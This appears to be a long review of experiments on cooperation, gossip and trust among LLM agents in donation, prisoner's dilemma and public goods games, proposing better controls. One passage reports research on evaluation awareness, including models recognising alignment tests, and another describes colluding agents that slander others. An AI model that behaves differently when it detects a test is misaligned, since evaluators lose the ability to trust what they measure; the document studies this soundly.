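Showing donors only the messages about their recipient would save space but make justified defection harder to recognise. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) defines good standing recursively, so to judge Max's refusal of Luke, a donor needs to know Luke's standing, which may depend on whom Luke refused. Messages about Max alone don't contain that information, so donors would be more likely to fall back on image scoring. They also couldn't check whether a report's author is reliable.

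The other limit Zhu and colleagues emphasise is pretraining. Their agents have already learned what praise and criticism mean and how people usually respond to them, so the experiments can't show how a population would develop a reputation system from nothing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the ALIGN study, partly addresses this. Its learner isn't a language model and starts with no information about whether a high or a low signal is good. It infers this by modelling how its actions and signals change other agents' later behaviour, and reaches 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation. But the other agents already follow a fixed norm such as Simple Standing, so the learner is discovering an existing convention, and the study leaves open how selfish agents might create one.

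### Controls for a gossip experiment

The most useful control would attach each message in the log to a random agent. Donors would still read the same number of messages, with the same mixture of praise and criticism. They would also need to know that the names were random, since otherwise they might still cooperate in the mistaken belief that it would improve their reputation. If cooperation stayed high, it would have to come from the talk itself or the tone it sets, because good conduct would no longer earn an agent a good record.

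A separate check should replace the names with neutral labels, or swap them between runs. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that visible identities affected the scores that 12 AI agents gave each other's answers. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, nearly all the models judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by the donors' names.

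Experimenters could also make posting optional and charge for it, in which case a selfish recipient should stay silent. If agents stopped posting, that would show that ALIGN's cooperation depends on the rule requiring them to post. If they kept paying to warn strangers, they would be acting generously despite their instructions.

Gossip is optional in RepuNet, so its results give some idea of what agents report voluntarily. In the energy scenario, Ren and colleagues classified about 90% of the gossip as positive, so few warnings circulated. This may partly explain why gossip mattered much less there than in ALIGN, although RepuNet's agents could also rely on their own experience of partners they met again.

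Finally, messages could reach only some of the agents. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) made this reach adjustable for reinforcement learners. Each learner forms opinions from what it sees, then averages them with the opinions of others within a set distance. A distance of zero keeps opinions private, an intermediate distance allows local gossip, and an unlimited distance shares opinions with everyone. Wu found that the distance affected cooperation in both games tested. However, the learners' rewards depend directly on their reputations, so reputation affects their incentives even if other agents don't treat them differently because of it.

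In ALIGN, the reward would have to come from other agents. By the threshold worked out earlier, helping is worthwhile if at least about 20% of later donors hear each report, or fewer if punishments last longer. Self-interested agents who know how far reports spread should therefore keep cooperating when half the population hears each report and stop when almost nobody does.

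## Testing whether agents respond to incentives or to wording

An ALIGN agent receives no real payoffs, only a description of them in its prompt. o4-mini's 98% cooperation rate when agents could gossip could be a response to the payoffs described or to wording that suggests a decent agent would help.

To test whether an agent responds to incentives or to wording, an experimenter can change the incentives while keeping most of the wording, or change only the wording. An agent that responds to incentives should behave differently when the incentives change but not when only the wording does.

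### Shortening or discounting the future

Zhu and colleagues varied the incentives while keeping gossip switched on throughout. They told some agents that the game would last exactly 36 rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | 36 rounds | Endless, γ = 0.1 | Endless, γ = 0.5 | Endless, γ = 0.99 |
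|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation can be in an agent's interest only if γ is at least 0.2. Selfish agents should therefore refuse at γ = 0.1, and also in the 36-round game if they expect the others to be selfish. At 0.5 and 0.99, the theory allows both helping and refusing.

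DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini closely matched these predictions. GPT-4o mini almost always helped, whatever its prompt said about the future. In the 36-round game, that may have been sensible if the other agents were likely to reward it, and its agents averaged 1.92 points a round, compared with 0.04 for o4-mini's. But at γ = 0.1, helping loses an agent more than it can gain, so an agent that helps isn't maximising what it was prompted to maximise.

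Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives while some chat models cooperate too much, but the results for individual models fit this pattern less well. Kimi-K2, which they class as a reasoning model, never helped in the 36-round game but helped 52% of the time at γ = 0.1, although refusing is the selfish choice in both. It seems to have responded to whether the game was finite and largely ignored the value of γ. DeepSeek's chat mode refused every time in the finite game and helped much more often when γ was above the threshold than when it was below.

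### Only the text changed

The program stopped all these games after 36 rounds, or four decisions per donor, regardless of the prompt. Setting γ to 0.1 did not end the game sooner or reduce the later payoffs. The comparison therefore measures how models respond to descriptions of different games, and the description of the endless game was false.

The prompt also described an impossible game, since it said that play would continue, but nine agents form only 36 pairs and no pair may meet twice. The two-way version has the same problem, since its five agents form ten pairs and play ten rounds. A careful agent could work this out once the public log contained all nine names, and could then reason back from the last round. The agents that kept cooperating either didn't notice or gave more weight to the statement that play would continue.

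DeepSeek Reasoner may have produced the contrast between 0% and 100% by comparing the value of helping with the value of refusing in each game. Or it may have recognised a standard exercise, since game theory courses teach that cooperation breaks down when players know which round is last and can survive between patient players when there is no last round. A model that had memorised this lesson would produce the same results without making the comparison.

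A crude version of the second explanation, in which the word "infinite" triggers cooperation, is already ruled out. Without gossip, o4-mini also read that the game was infinite and that γ was 0.99, and it never helped. DeepSeek's written justification at γ = 0.5 is more direct evidence of calculation. It puts the value of cooperating at about 2 and the value of defecting at about −0.333. The formula for cooperating gives

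(0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.5²) = 2.

The other number is what an agent would get if it refused once, never received help again and kept helping others:

−0.5²/(1 − 0.5²) ≈ −0.333.

An agent with a ruined reputation would do better to stop helping and get 0, but that is still less than 2. Neither value appears in the published prompt, and a textbook is unlikely to contain both for these exact payoffs. The model seems to have calculated them in this case, but we can't tell from a single published example how often it did so.

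### Hints about equilibrium

The prompts also told agents how to solve the game. They recommended backward induction, the argument that leads to universal refusal, in the finite version, and the one-shot deviation principle, which means checking whether departing from a strategy for a single step would raise your total payoff, in the endless one. Both versions told donors to ask themselves, "Would deviating at this step improve my total expected payoff?"

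Zhu and colleagues removed the equilibrium text from the endless games but kept the question about deviating in the prompt. The table compares cooperation in the donation game at γ = 0.99.

| Model | With equilibrium text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 91% |
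| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 69% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 46% |

They conclude that the text made no significant difference. This is fair for DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini, whose cooperation evidently didn't depend on the text. It is less convincing for Kimi-K2, whose cooperation fell from 70% to 14% in the two-way game, a drop of more than three times the combined standard error.

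The more useful test would remove the equilibrium text from the prompt in the finite game. Without that test, we can't tell whether DeepSeek Reasoner refused because it worked out that cooperation would unravel or because the prompt mentioned the argument for refusing. We can't tell at γ = 0.1 either, because Zhu and colleagues left the equilibrium text in place there too.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

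An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seems to suggest the opposite. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In a group of seven, a contributor gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it puts in. Before contributing, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions.

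OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens, and 69% of the time it gave 5 or fewer, the study's threshold for free-riding. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, averaged 18.7 and never free-rode. But another reasoning model, o3-mini at its medium setting, averaged 11 tokens and also never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting each come from a single run.

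Zhu and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, although Zhu and colleagues present them as contrary. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' program shuffled the agents' identities every round, so no agent could earn a lasting reputation. Free-riding is then the selfish choice in a large group, unless sanctions in the same round offset the gain. This setup is closer to ALIGN without gossip, where o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner never helped. The disagreement is about how reasoning affects cooperation in general, and ALIGN has better evidence on this because it tested the same models with and without a reason to cooperate.

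*Corrupted by Reasoning* shows that a reasoning model can play selfishly without being told to, at least when the prompt describes a public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, yet o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". ALIGN can't show this because its prompts instruct agents to maximise their own payoff.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that models cooperated less and punished free-riders less when they reasoned. The study tested every combination of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, and including o1 lowered cooperation over repeated rounds. But the difference between reasoning and chat models may be shrinking. Apart from GPT-4o, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested generally defected in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first.

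### The same game in different words

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote their game as a "community project initiative" in which members made investments. Llama's contributions hardly changed, but o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. The researchers describe the behaviour as robust to the new wording. Because they ran the reworded game only once, it is hard to say whether o1-mini responded to the friendlier language or the drop was chance.

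In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested wording much more thoroughly. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They kept the payoffs fixed and varied how the prompt presented the agent's strategic persona, the game and the history of play. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

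| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain persona and 23.0% when given a more descriptive version of it. This difference is nearly as large as the effect of the horizon on o4-mini, although the payoffs were the same. A descriptive persona may have connotations that its writer didn't intend, so some of the difference could be a reasonable response to a slightly different instruction. Framing the game in terms of morality or risk had a much smaller effect.

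Three of the four models were more sensitive to the persona's format when they played a copy of themselves than when they played fixed strategies, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive when it played a copy of itself. Switching the format from plain to descriptive changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. A small shift in one agent's behaviour changes its partner's response, which in turn changes the first agent's next move. A harmless-looking phrase could therefore have a large effect in populations of identical agents, which all three main studies use.

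*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports tests with the same three framings of the game that Ye and colleagues used, so the two sets of results shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Both support running an experiment with several equivalent prompts before attributing its result to an incentive.

### Recognising the game

Rewording a game may not stop a model from recognising it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this argument about an experiment in which agents earned points by choosing the same word as their partner. The researchers who ran it had concluded that the agents developed social conventions spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success,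 and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and knew the best move, and many predicted the outcome. The agents could therefore have been reproducing published findings from their training data.

ALIGN tells its agents in the prompt that they are playing a donation game or, in the two-way version, a prisoner's dilemma. Many papers on these games, published long before the models existed, explain how reputation sustains cooperation.

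But a model that recognises a game may also be reasoning about it. An economist who recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma can still work out what to do at an unfamiliar discount factor. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games. They show that the usual evidence can't distinguish recall from reasoning.

Researchers have suggested several ways to make recall less useful:

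- **Neutral labels.** *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a choice between yellow and blue, with no hint of game theory, and expects models to play less like theorists and more like people. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such disguises work, because the payoffs still reveal the structure.
- **Generated stories.** *Framing the Game* (2025) uses a program to produce new contexts for each game, and describes this as only a partial defence against memorisation.
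- **New payoffs.** *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on freshly drawn payoff tables. Their answers then stayed almost the same when the experimenters reordered the options or rescaled the payoffs, as a sound method requires. But the models solved only 7% of games with twelve options per player.

A model may also detect that it is in some kind of test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from an evaluation and one from ordinary use, the classifiers identified the evaluation prompt more than 70% of the time for every model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluation awareness increased with model size across 15 models. Some models also state that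 they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified alignment tests and often their exact purpose.

It's hard to predict how test awareness would affect a donation game. ALIGN's prompts call for a justification based on "Subgame Perfect Equilibrium reasoning", so a model might take them for an economics exam and refuse to donate in the finite game. A model that took them for a test of character might donate even in the finite game. Test awareness could therefore explain either o4-mini's results or GPT-4o mini's, so it is a useful hypothesis only if an experimenter varies how much the prompt looks like a test.

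### Games that really end at random

The simplest improvement is to make the statement about the future true. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents read the probability that play continues after each round, such as 99%, and the program uses that probability. The program stops games at 500 rounds, but at 99% fewer than 1% of games would last that long.

A test of incentives needs to state the relevant rules in the prompt as well as implement them in the program. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier description of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which said that the number of rounds was hidden but had a known upper limit. The models had not been told the limit. Their cooperation, which stayed between 89% and 95% in each block of rounds through round 15, could therefore be an equilibrium of the game as presented to them.

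Models have not always followed the incentives when researchers have used random endings. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini became less forgiving as the chance of ending rose. After its partner had exploited it, its chance of cooperating again fell from 3.4% in the 10% condition to 1.7% in the 25% condition, and at 75% it always defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving at 25% and always cooperated at 75%, even though a selfish player has the least reason to cooperate in that condition.

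The tournaments involve different models and direct reciprocity, so they don't contradict o4-mini's results in ALIGN. But they suggest that such a clean response to the discount factor may depend on prompts that spell out the game theory.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) copied a human experiment that tests whether players cooperate because the game might continue or because it lasts longer. Some players know that after each round, another follows with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Others know that they will play exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds, the average lengths of the random games. The human subjects cooperated as follows.

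| Average length | Random ending | Fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 27% | 10% |
| 4 rounds | 38% | 21% |

People cooperated much more when the game ended at random than when they knew which round was last, but the rates were almost the same when there was certainly no second round. The six models that Zheng and colleagues tested also cooperated more when future interaction was possible, though the increase was smaller than in people. ALIGN's horizon test did not match the lengths of its games, since its endless game was supposedly far longer than its finite one.

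### A better test

A better experiment would combine a real random ending, unfamiliar payoffs and a story without game-theory vocabulary. Suppose each agent runs a workshop and can lend a machine to another workshop for a day. The owner loses 8 hours of work by lending, and the borrower saves more than that. The borrower then tells the other workshops whether it got the machine. The prompt states the probability that the scheme continues for another week, and the program uses that same probability to decide at random whether it does.

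*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) removes some of the cues that could identify the game. Its prompt gives a 70% chance of another round and never names the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it keeps the textbook payoffs and the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the workshop version, the prompt would simply tell agents to end up with as many hours as possible, without using the terms "horizon", "discount factor", "rational" or "equilibrium".

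The payoffs should vary as well as the chance of continuing (the discount factor). Zhu and colleagues changed only the discount factor, so a model could get the right answer by associating low numbers with defection, which the following design prevents.

| Chance of another week | Hours saved by borrower | Chance needed for lending to pay | Selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 7% | Lend, if others reward it |
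| 10% | 40 | 20% | Refuse |
| 50% | 40 | 20% | Lend, if others reward it |
| 50% | 12 | 67% | Refuse |

A model has to combine the numbers to respond correctly to all four rows. If it used only the chance of continuing, it would treat the two 10% rows alike, and if it used only the borrower's gain, it would treat the two 40-hour rows alike.

Partners would rarely run out in these short games. If 20 agents alternate between owning and borrowing, each has ten possible partners. With a 50% chance of continuing each week, only about one game in a thousand would last more than ten weeks, and the program could add new workshops in those cases. Agents that carried memories from one game to the next could also check whether the stated odds were true.

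Experimenters should run all four rows in several stories and in a textbook version, then compare the effect of changing the payoffs with the effect of changing the story. If agents followed the incentives only in the textbook version, they might be recalling a lesson, or they might need the textbook vocabulary to see that the lesson applies. Either way, the result would be a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary tasks, which rarely specify a discount factor.

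Separate copies of the model should also say whether each story resembles a known game and how many hours an agent should expect to gain or lose by lending. If the model gets the arithmetic wrong, it may have misunderstood the story, so its choices are weak evidence of its motives. A model that names the game every time could still be weighing gains and losses, because recognising a donation game isn't enough for an agent to know that it should lend in the first row and refuse in the last.

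## Changing the partners and adding dishonest agents

In all three main studies, every agent in a population runs on the same model. Such agents tend to make the same choices, read a record the same way and expect the same things of one another. They may therefore cooperate for reasons that have little to do with reputation, and may stop cooperating when they meet other kinds of agents.

### Cooperating with copies

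Suppose two agents play ALIGN's two-way donation game once, with b = 5 and c = 1. Whichever action one of them takes, the other takes the same action with probability p. An agent that cooperates can then expect

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

points, and an agent that defects can expect 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better if p is above 60%. At 95%, it is worth 3.75 points and defecting is worth 0.25, although nobody keeps records and the agents never play again.

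Decision theorists disagree about whether a selfish agent should reason this way. Under standard game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause its partner's and defecting earns 1 point more whatever the partner does. The calculation above treats the agent's choice as evidence about its partner's, which seems more reasonable when both agents run the same program.

Language models respond to information about similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents typically defected in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation emerged as the similarity score they were shown rose. The study discusses agents that know only that they gave the same responses 95% of the time in earlier evaluations. That figure could mislead them. Two agents that independently defect 95% of the time will match in about 90% of games, but when one cooperates, the other has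 only a 5% chance of cooperating.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested a simpler cue. Four models played a repeated public goods game, and the prompt described their opponents either as "another AI agent" or as themselves. The description significantly changed how much the models cooperated. Long and Teplica warn that agents might discriminate for or against each other without anyone intending it.

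Similarity between agents can't by itself explain ALIGN's main result. The o4-mini agents were copies of one another with and without gossip, but they helped each other only when they could gossip. Being copies may still have made gossip more effective, because a donor has reason to earn praise only if later donors will reward it, and a model that rewards praise can correctly expect its copies to do the same.

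In a mixed population, that expectation could be wrong. If some donors respond to reports and the others treat everyone alike, helping is worthwhile as long as about 20% of donors respond. There could therefore still be an incentive to help when many agents ignore reports, but a selfish donor would need to know roughly how many did. Zhu and colleagues leave populations of agents with different capabilities to future work.

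### Selection among written strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in advance instead of choosing each move. The strategies, which were aggressive, cooperative or neutral, became Python programs. The researchers then simulated a Moran process, in which successful agents are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent. According to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary, both models were biased towards cooperation, and Claude had more difficulty writing effective aggressive strategies.

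Unlike a language model, a simple strategy program makes choices that don't depend on whether its partner is a copy. But selection favours strategies that do well against themselves, because a strategy is paired with more copies of itself as it spreads. An aggressive program may do well while rare but badly once most of its partners are aggressive too. As in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulation, any cooperation comes from direct reciprocity.

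Not every later study has found the bias towards cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar found it again with newer models in populations of 12, but notes that this appears to conflict with later work by Willis and others, in which newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds.

### Four ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, compared four arrangements, one of which was supplying records (reputation). In the other three, the models played in every possible match-up.

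Under repetition, agents keep the same partners and see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, they change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record, with or without the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, an agent can let a mediator choose for it. The mediator's plan is public, and a good plan is to cooperate if every agent delegates and defect if only some do. Under a contract, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Agents propose mediator and contract designs and vote on them before they play.

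The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveller's Dilemma, and a trust game in which both players choose simultaneously. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper seller earns more, so each wants to slightly undercut the other. The table uses the earlier payoff scale, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

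| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation: partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation: earlier partners too | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

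Reputation did worse than repetition in every game, so most of these models cooperated less when their partners kept changing. Reputation's effect also varied widely around its average. It came fairly close to contracts in the trust game and had almost no effect in the Traveller's Dilemma.

If both roles count equally, the trust game's 67% average payoff measures how often investors invested. Each investment gives the two players 20 points between them whether or not the trustee shares, so the average would be just as high if every trustee had kept the money.

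When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among the models, payoffs rose to about 100% under mediation and contracts, much as they had under repetition, but fell from 7% to 2% with no arrangement. Selection can change how the models rank. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second most successful to second least successful. Selection also removed three of the six models or settings in that game, so a population that starts out mixed can end up closer to a population of copies.

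The simulation needs a payoff for each pairing of models, but reputation doesn't provide one because an agent's income depends on everyone it meets and on whom they have met. Researchers would have to run populations with many different mixtures of models to find out whether selection would help reputation too.

### Why contracts did better than reputation

A contract can free an agent from having to guess what others will do. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that makes each player pay 2 points to the other if the other cooperates. Cooperating then earns a player 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

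| Partner's move | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Defect | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 point more than defecting, whatever the partner does. But under reputation, an agent that cooperates gives up a point immediately and gains only if later partners read its record and reward it. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the agents' written reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions under reputation. Reasoning about reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation.

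Reputation also works only if some agents behave well at the start. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time, which left few good records to reward. Contracts can work for the whole group if just one agent makes a good proposal. In three of the four games, at least one proposed contract won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents accepted the winning contracts even more often.

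Tewolde and colleagues were surprised by the gap because they prove that each arrangement can support full cooperation in equilibrium. But their proof for reputation assumes complete records, including those of earlier partners, and a norm that excuses justified defection. The agents saw records of only three rounds, and for records that short, the proof establishes a weaker kind of equilibrium, which may depend on threats that agents would have no reason to carry out.

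The comparison also favours contracts because the program enforces them. Once everyone has signed, nobody can refuse to pay, whereas reputation relies on other agents to punish. The gap between the two therefore partly measures the value of enforcement, and contracts cannot replace reputation where nobody can enforce them.

Contracts can also leave some agents worse off. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. The margins of error were large, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

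### Replacing one agent with a defector

To test whether an agent in a cooperative population would have gained by defecting, an experimenter can run the simulation again with that agent replaced by a defector, then compare the defector's payoff with that of the agent it replaced. If the defector earns more, the cooperators were not maximising their own payoffs, even if average payoffs were high.

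In ALIGN's donation game, each agent is a donor four times and a recipient four times. If everyone helps, each agent receives 20 points, gives up 4, and finishes with 16. A defector saves the 4 points but loses 5 each time a donor refuses to help it. Defecting therefore scores lower than helping once donors refuse more than 20% of the time, and with only four turns as a recipient, a single refusal is enough. The table's figures leave out discounting and are based on the assumption that the other eight agents always help one another.

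| Times the defector is refused | Defector's points | Average for the other eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 14.0 |

The right comparison for the defector's score is the 16 points it would have earned by cooperating, not its neighbours' scores. After being refused once, the defector has 1 point less than if it had cooperated, though it is still ahead of the others because its own refusals have reduced their combined score by 20 points.

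GPT-4o mini would fail this test in the two-way game without gossip, where it cooperated 91% of the time. Later partners could not learn that an agent had defected, so a lone defector would probably have gone unpunished and earned more than the cooperators.

### ALIGN's greedy agent

Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent to ALIGN that always defects and never posts a message. The other agents helped it less as they gained experience with it, and most of their messages about it were negative. Reasoning models criticised it more harshly than chat models did. This greedy agent was Max, whose behaviour Luke called "harmful".

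Falling cooperation is a good sign, but it doesn't establish that greed left the agent worse off. Suppose the chance of refusal over the greedy agent's four turns as a recipient is 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. It can expect to lose 3 points from 0.6 refusals, which still leaves it 1 point ahead. If the chances are 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%, it can expect to lose 6 points from 1.2 refusals, and it would have done better to cooperate. The test therefore depends on the total number of refusals, or on the agent's earnings with and without greed.

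The greedy agent's silence also makes it easier to punish, because a donor that refuses it doesn't risk a complaint. A harder test would use a greedy agent that defects as a donor and complains whenever another agent refuses to help it.

### Two colluding agents

Zhu and colleagues' other attack comes closer to this. Two colluding agents always defect, praise each other and falsely criticise everyone else. With most of the eight models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues conclude that capable agents compare reports with one another and discount the false ones.

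The rules of the game may partly explain this result. If the colluders belong to a standard group of nine in which only recipients post, they meet each other once, so they can post only one false compliment between them. Each colluder also refuses at least three ordinary agents, all of whom can report the refusal.

The colluders can do more damage with criticism. They receive seven of the 28 donations that ordinary agents have a chance to make, so they write a quarter of the reports about those agents. If donors look only at a recipient's latest report and everyone else's reports are accurate, an ordinary agent gets a good report three times in four by helping and never by refusing. A good report brings a reward only if the next donor is one of the five ordinary agents among the seven possible donors. The expected reward for giving up 1 point is therefore about 2.7 points in the next round,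 so honest agents still have good reason to help.

The outcome would be very different under the unforgiving strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof. There, one report of defection permanently ends an agent's income, so seven false reports could ruin all seven ordinary agents. A community that faces slander therefore needs a way for members to recover their reputations, even if they are selfish and never make mistakes.

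A positive gap in earnings between ordinary agents and colluders also doesn't show how well the ordinary agents did. If slander halved their earnings and the colluders earned even less, the gap would still be positive. Comparing the ordinary agents' earnings with and without the colluders would show how much the attack harmed them.

### New names and multiple identities

An agent with a bad reputation could also abandon its name and return as a stranger. None of the three main studies allows this, and neither does *CoopEval*, where every agent keeps its number. Vallinder and Hughes introduce six new agents in each generation, but the survivors also start the new game without records, so the newcomers aren't strangers among agents with established reputations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled every agent's identity, so their results can't show what happens when only a few agents change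 their names.

The payoffs in ALIGN's game give a rough estimate of what a defector could gain by changing names. If it takes a new name after every refusal, without penalty, and donors always help strangers, it receives 5 points each time it is a recipient and never loses points by helping anyone. It therefore finishes with 20 points instead of 16. Even perfectly honest gossip makes no difference, because every bad report is about a name the defector no longer uses.

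Donors can prevent this by refusing strangers more than 20% of the time, but then an honest newcomer that needs help before it has had a chance to give any loses an average of just over 1 point. Alternatively, the community could charge slightly more than 1 point for each new name. That is more than a defector saves by refusing to help, and honest agents would be charged only once.

Current models may trust strangers too much for the first solution to arise by itself. *CoopEval*'s agents cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had recently cooperated. If they treated late arrivals the same way, even an agent with a good record might gain by changing its name. But the partners without a history appeared at the start, when everyone was new, and agents might be more suspicious of a stranger who arrives in round 20.

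One operator could also run several agents under different names. ALIGN's two colluders behave much as two such agents would, so that experiment comes closest to testing multiple identities. The attack becomes much stronger with more names. If one operator controlled five of the nine agents, it would write an average of 63% of the reports about honest agents and half of those about its own. A donor that believed the majority would then often misjudge honest agents. If agents could post reports without having met anyone, the operator would need far fewer names.

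True records from the experimenter would stop the slander but not the false reputations, because the operator's agents could earn good records by actually helping one another. Each donation would take 1 point from one agent and give 5 to another, so the operator would gain 4 points while improving its own reputation. To resist this, donors would have to consider whom an agent helped as well as how often, but in *CoopEval* the agents did no better when they had that information.

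The lone-defector test could measure both problems. An experimenter could charge the defector fees from 0 to 5 points for new names, then let it run two, three or more agents at once. If donors help all strangers, a selfish agent should defect and rename itself when the fee is below 1 point, and cooperate under its old name when the fee is higher.

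## Measuring trust and comparing it with human behaviour

Researchers usually study whether agents trust strangers by having them play the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the money triples, and the trustee may return some of it. Many of these studies compare language models with people, because a model that behaved like people could stand in for them in experiments.

### Amounts, beliefs and reasons

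*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes trust as voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about the other player. Researchers can measure the exposure by how much an agent sends, and the beliefs by asking how much it expects back. They can also read the reasons it writes for its choice, but these measures often give inconsistent results.

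The amount an investor sends is easy to record but hard to interpret. An investor that sends $6 gives the trustee $18, and profits only if more than a third of that comes back. If it cares only about money, it should send everything when it expects more than a third back and nothing when it expects less. But it may also send money out of kindness, since the trustee gains $3 for every dollar sent, or because half sounds like a reasonable answer. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) used 36 investment prompts and found that models mostly sent nothing, the whole budget or a simple fraction of it, and the fractions look more like habit than calculation.

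Stated trust and the amount sent can also move in opposite directions. *Social Priors* (2026) compares a model with two further-trained versions, one prosocial and one antisocial. The antisocial version scored lower on a trust questionnaire, but it sent more money than the original model to partners without a record.

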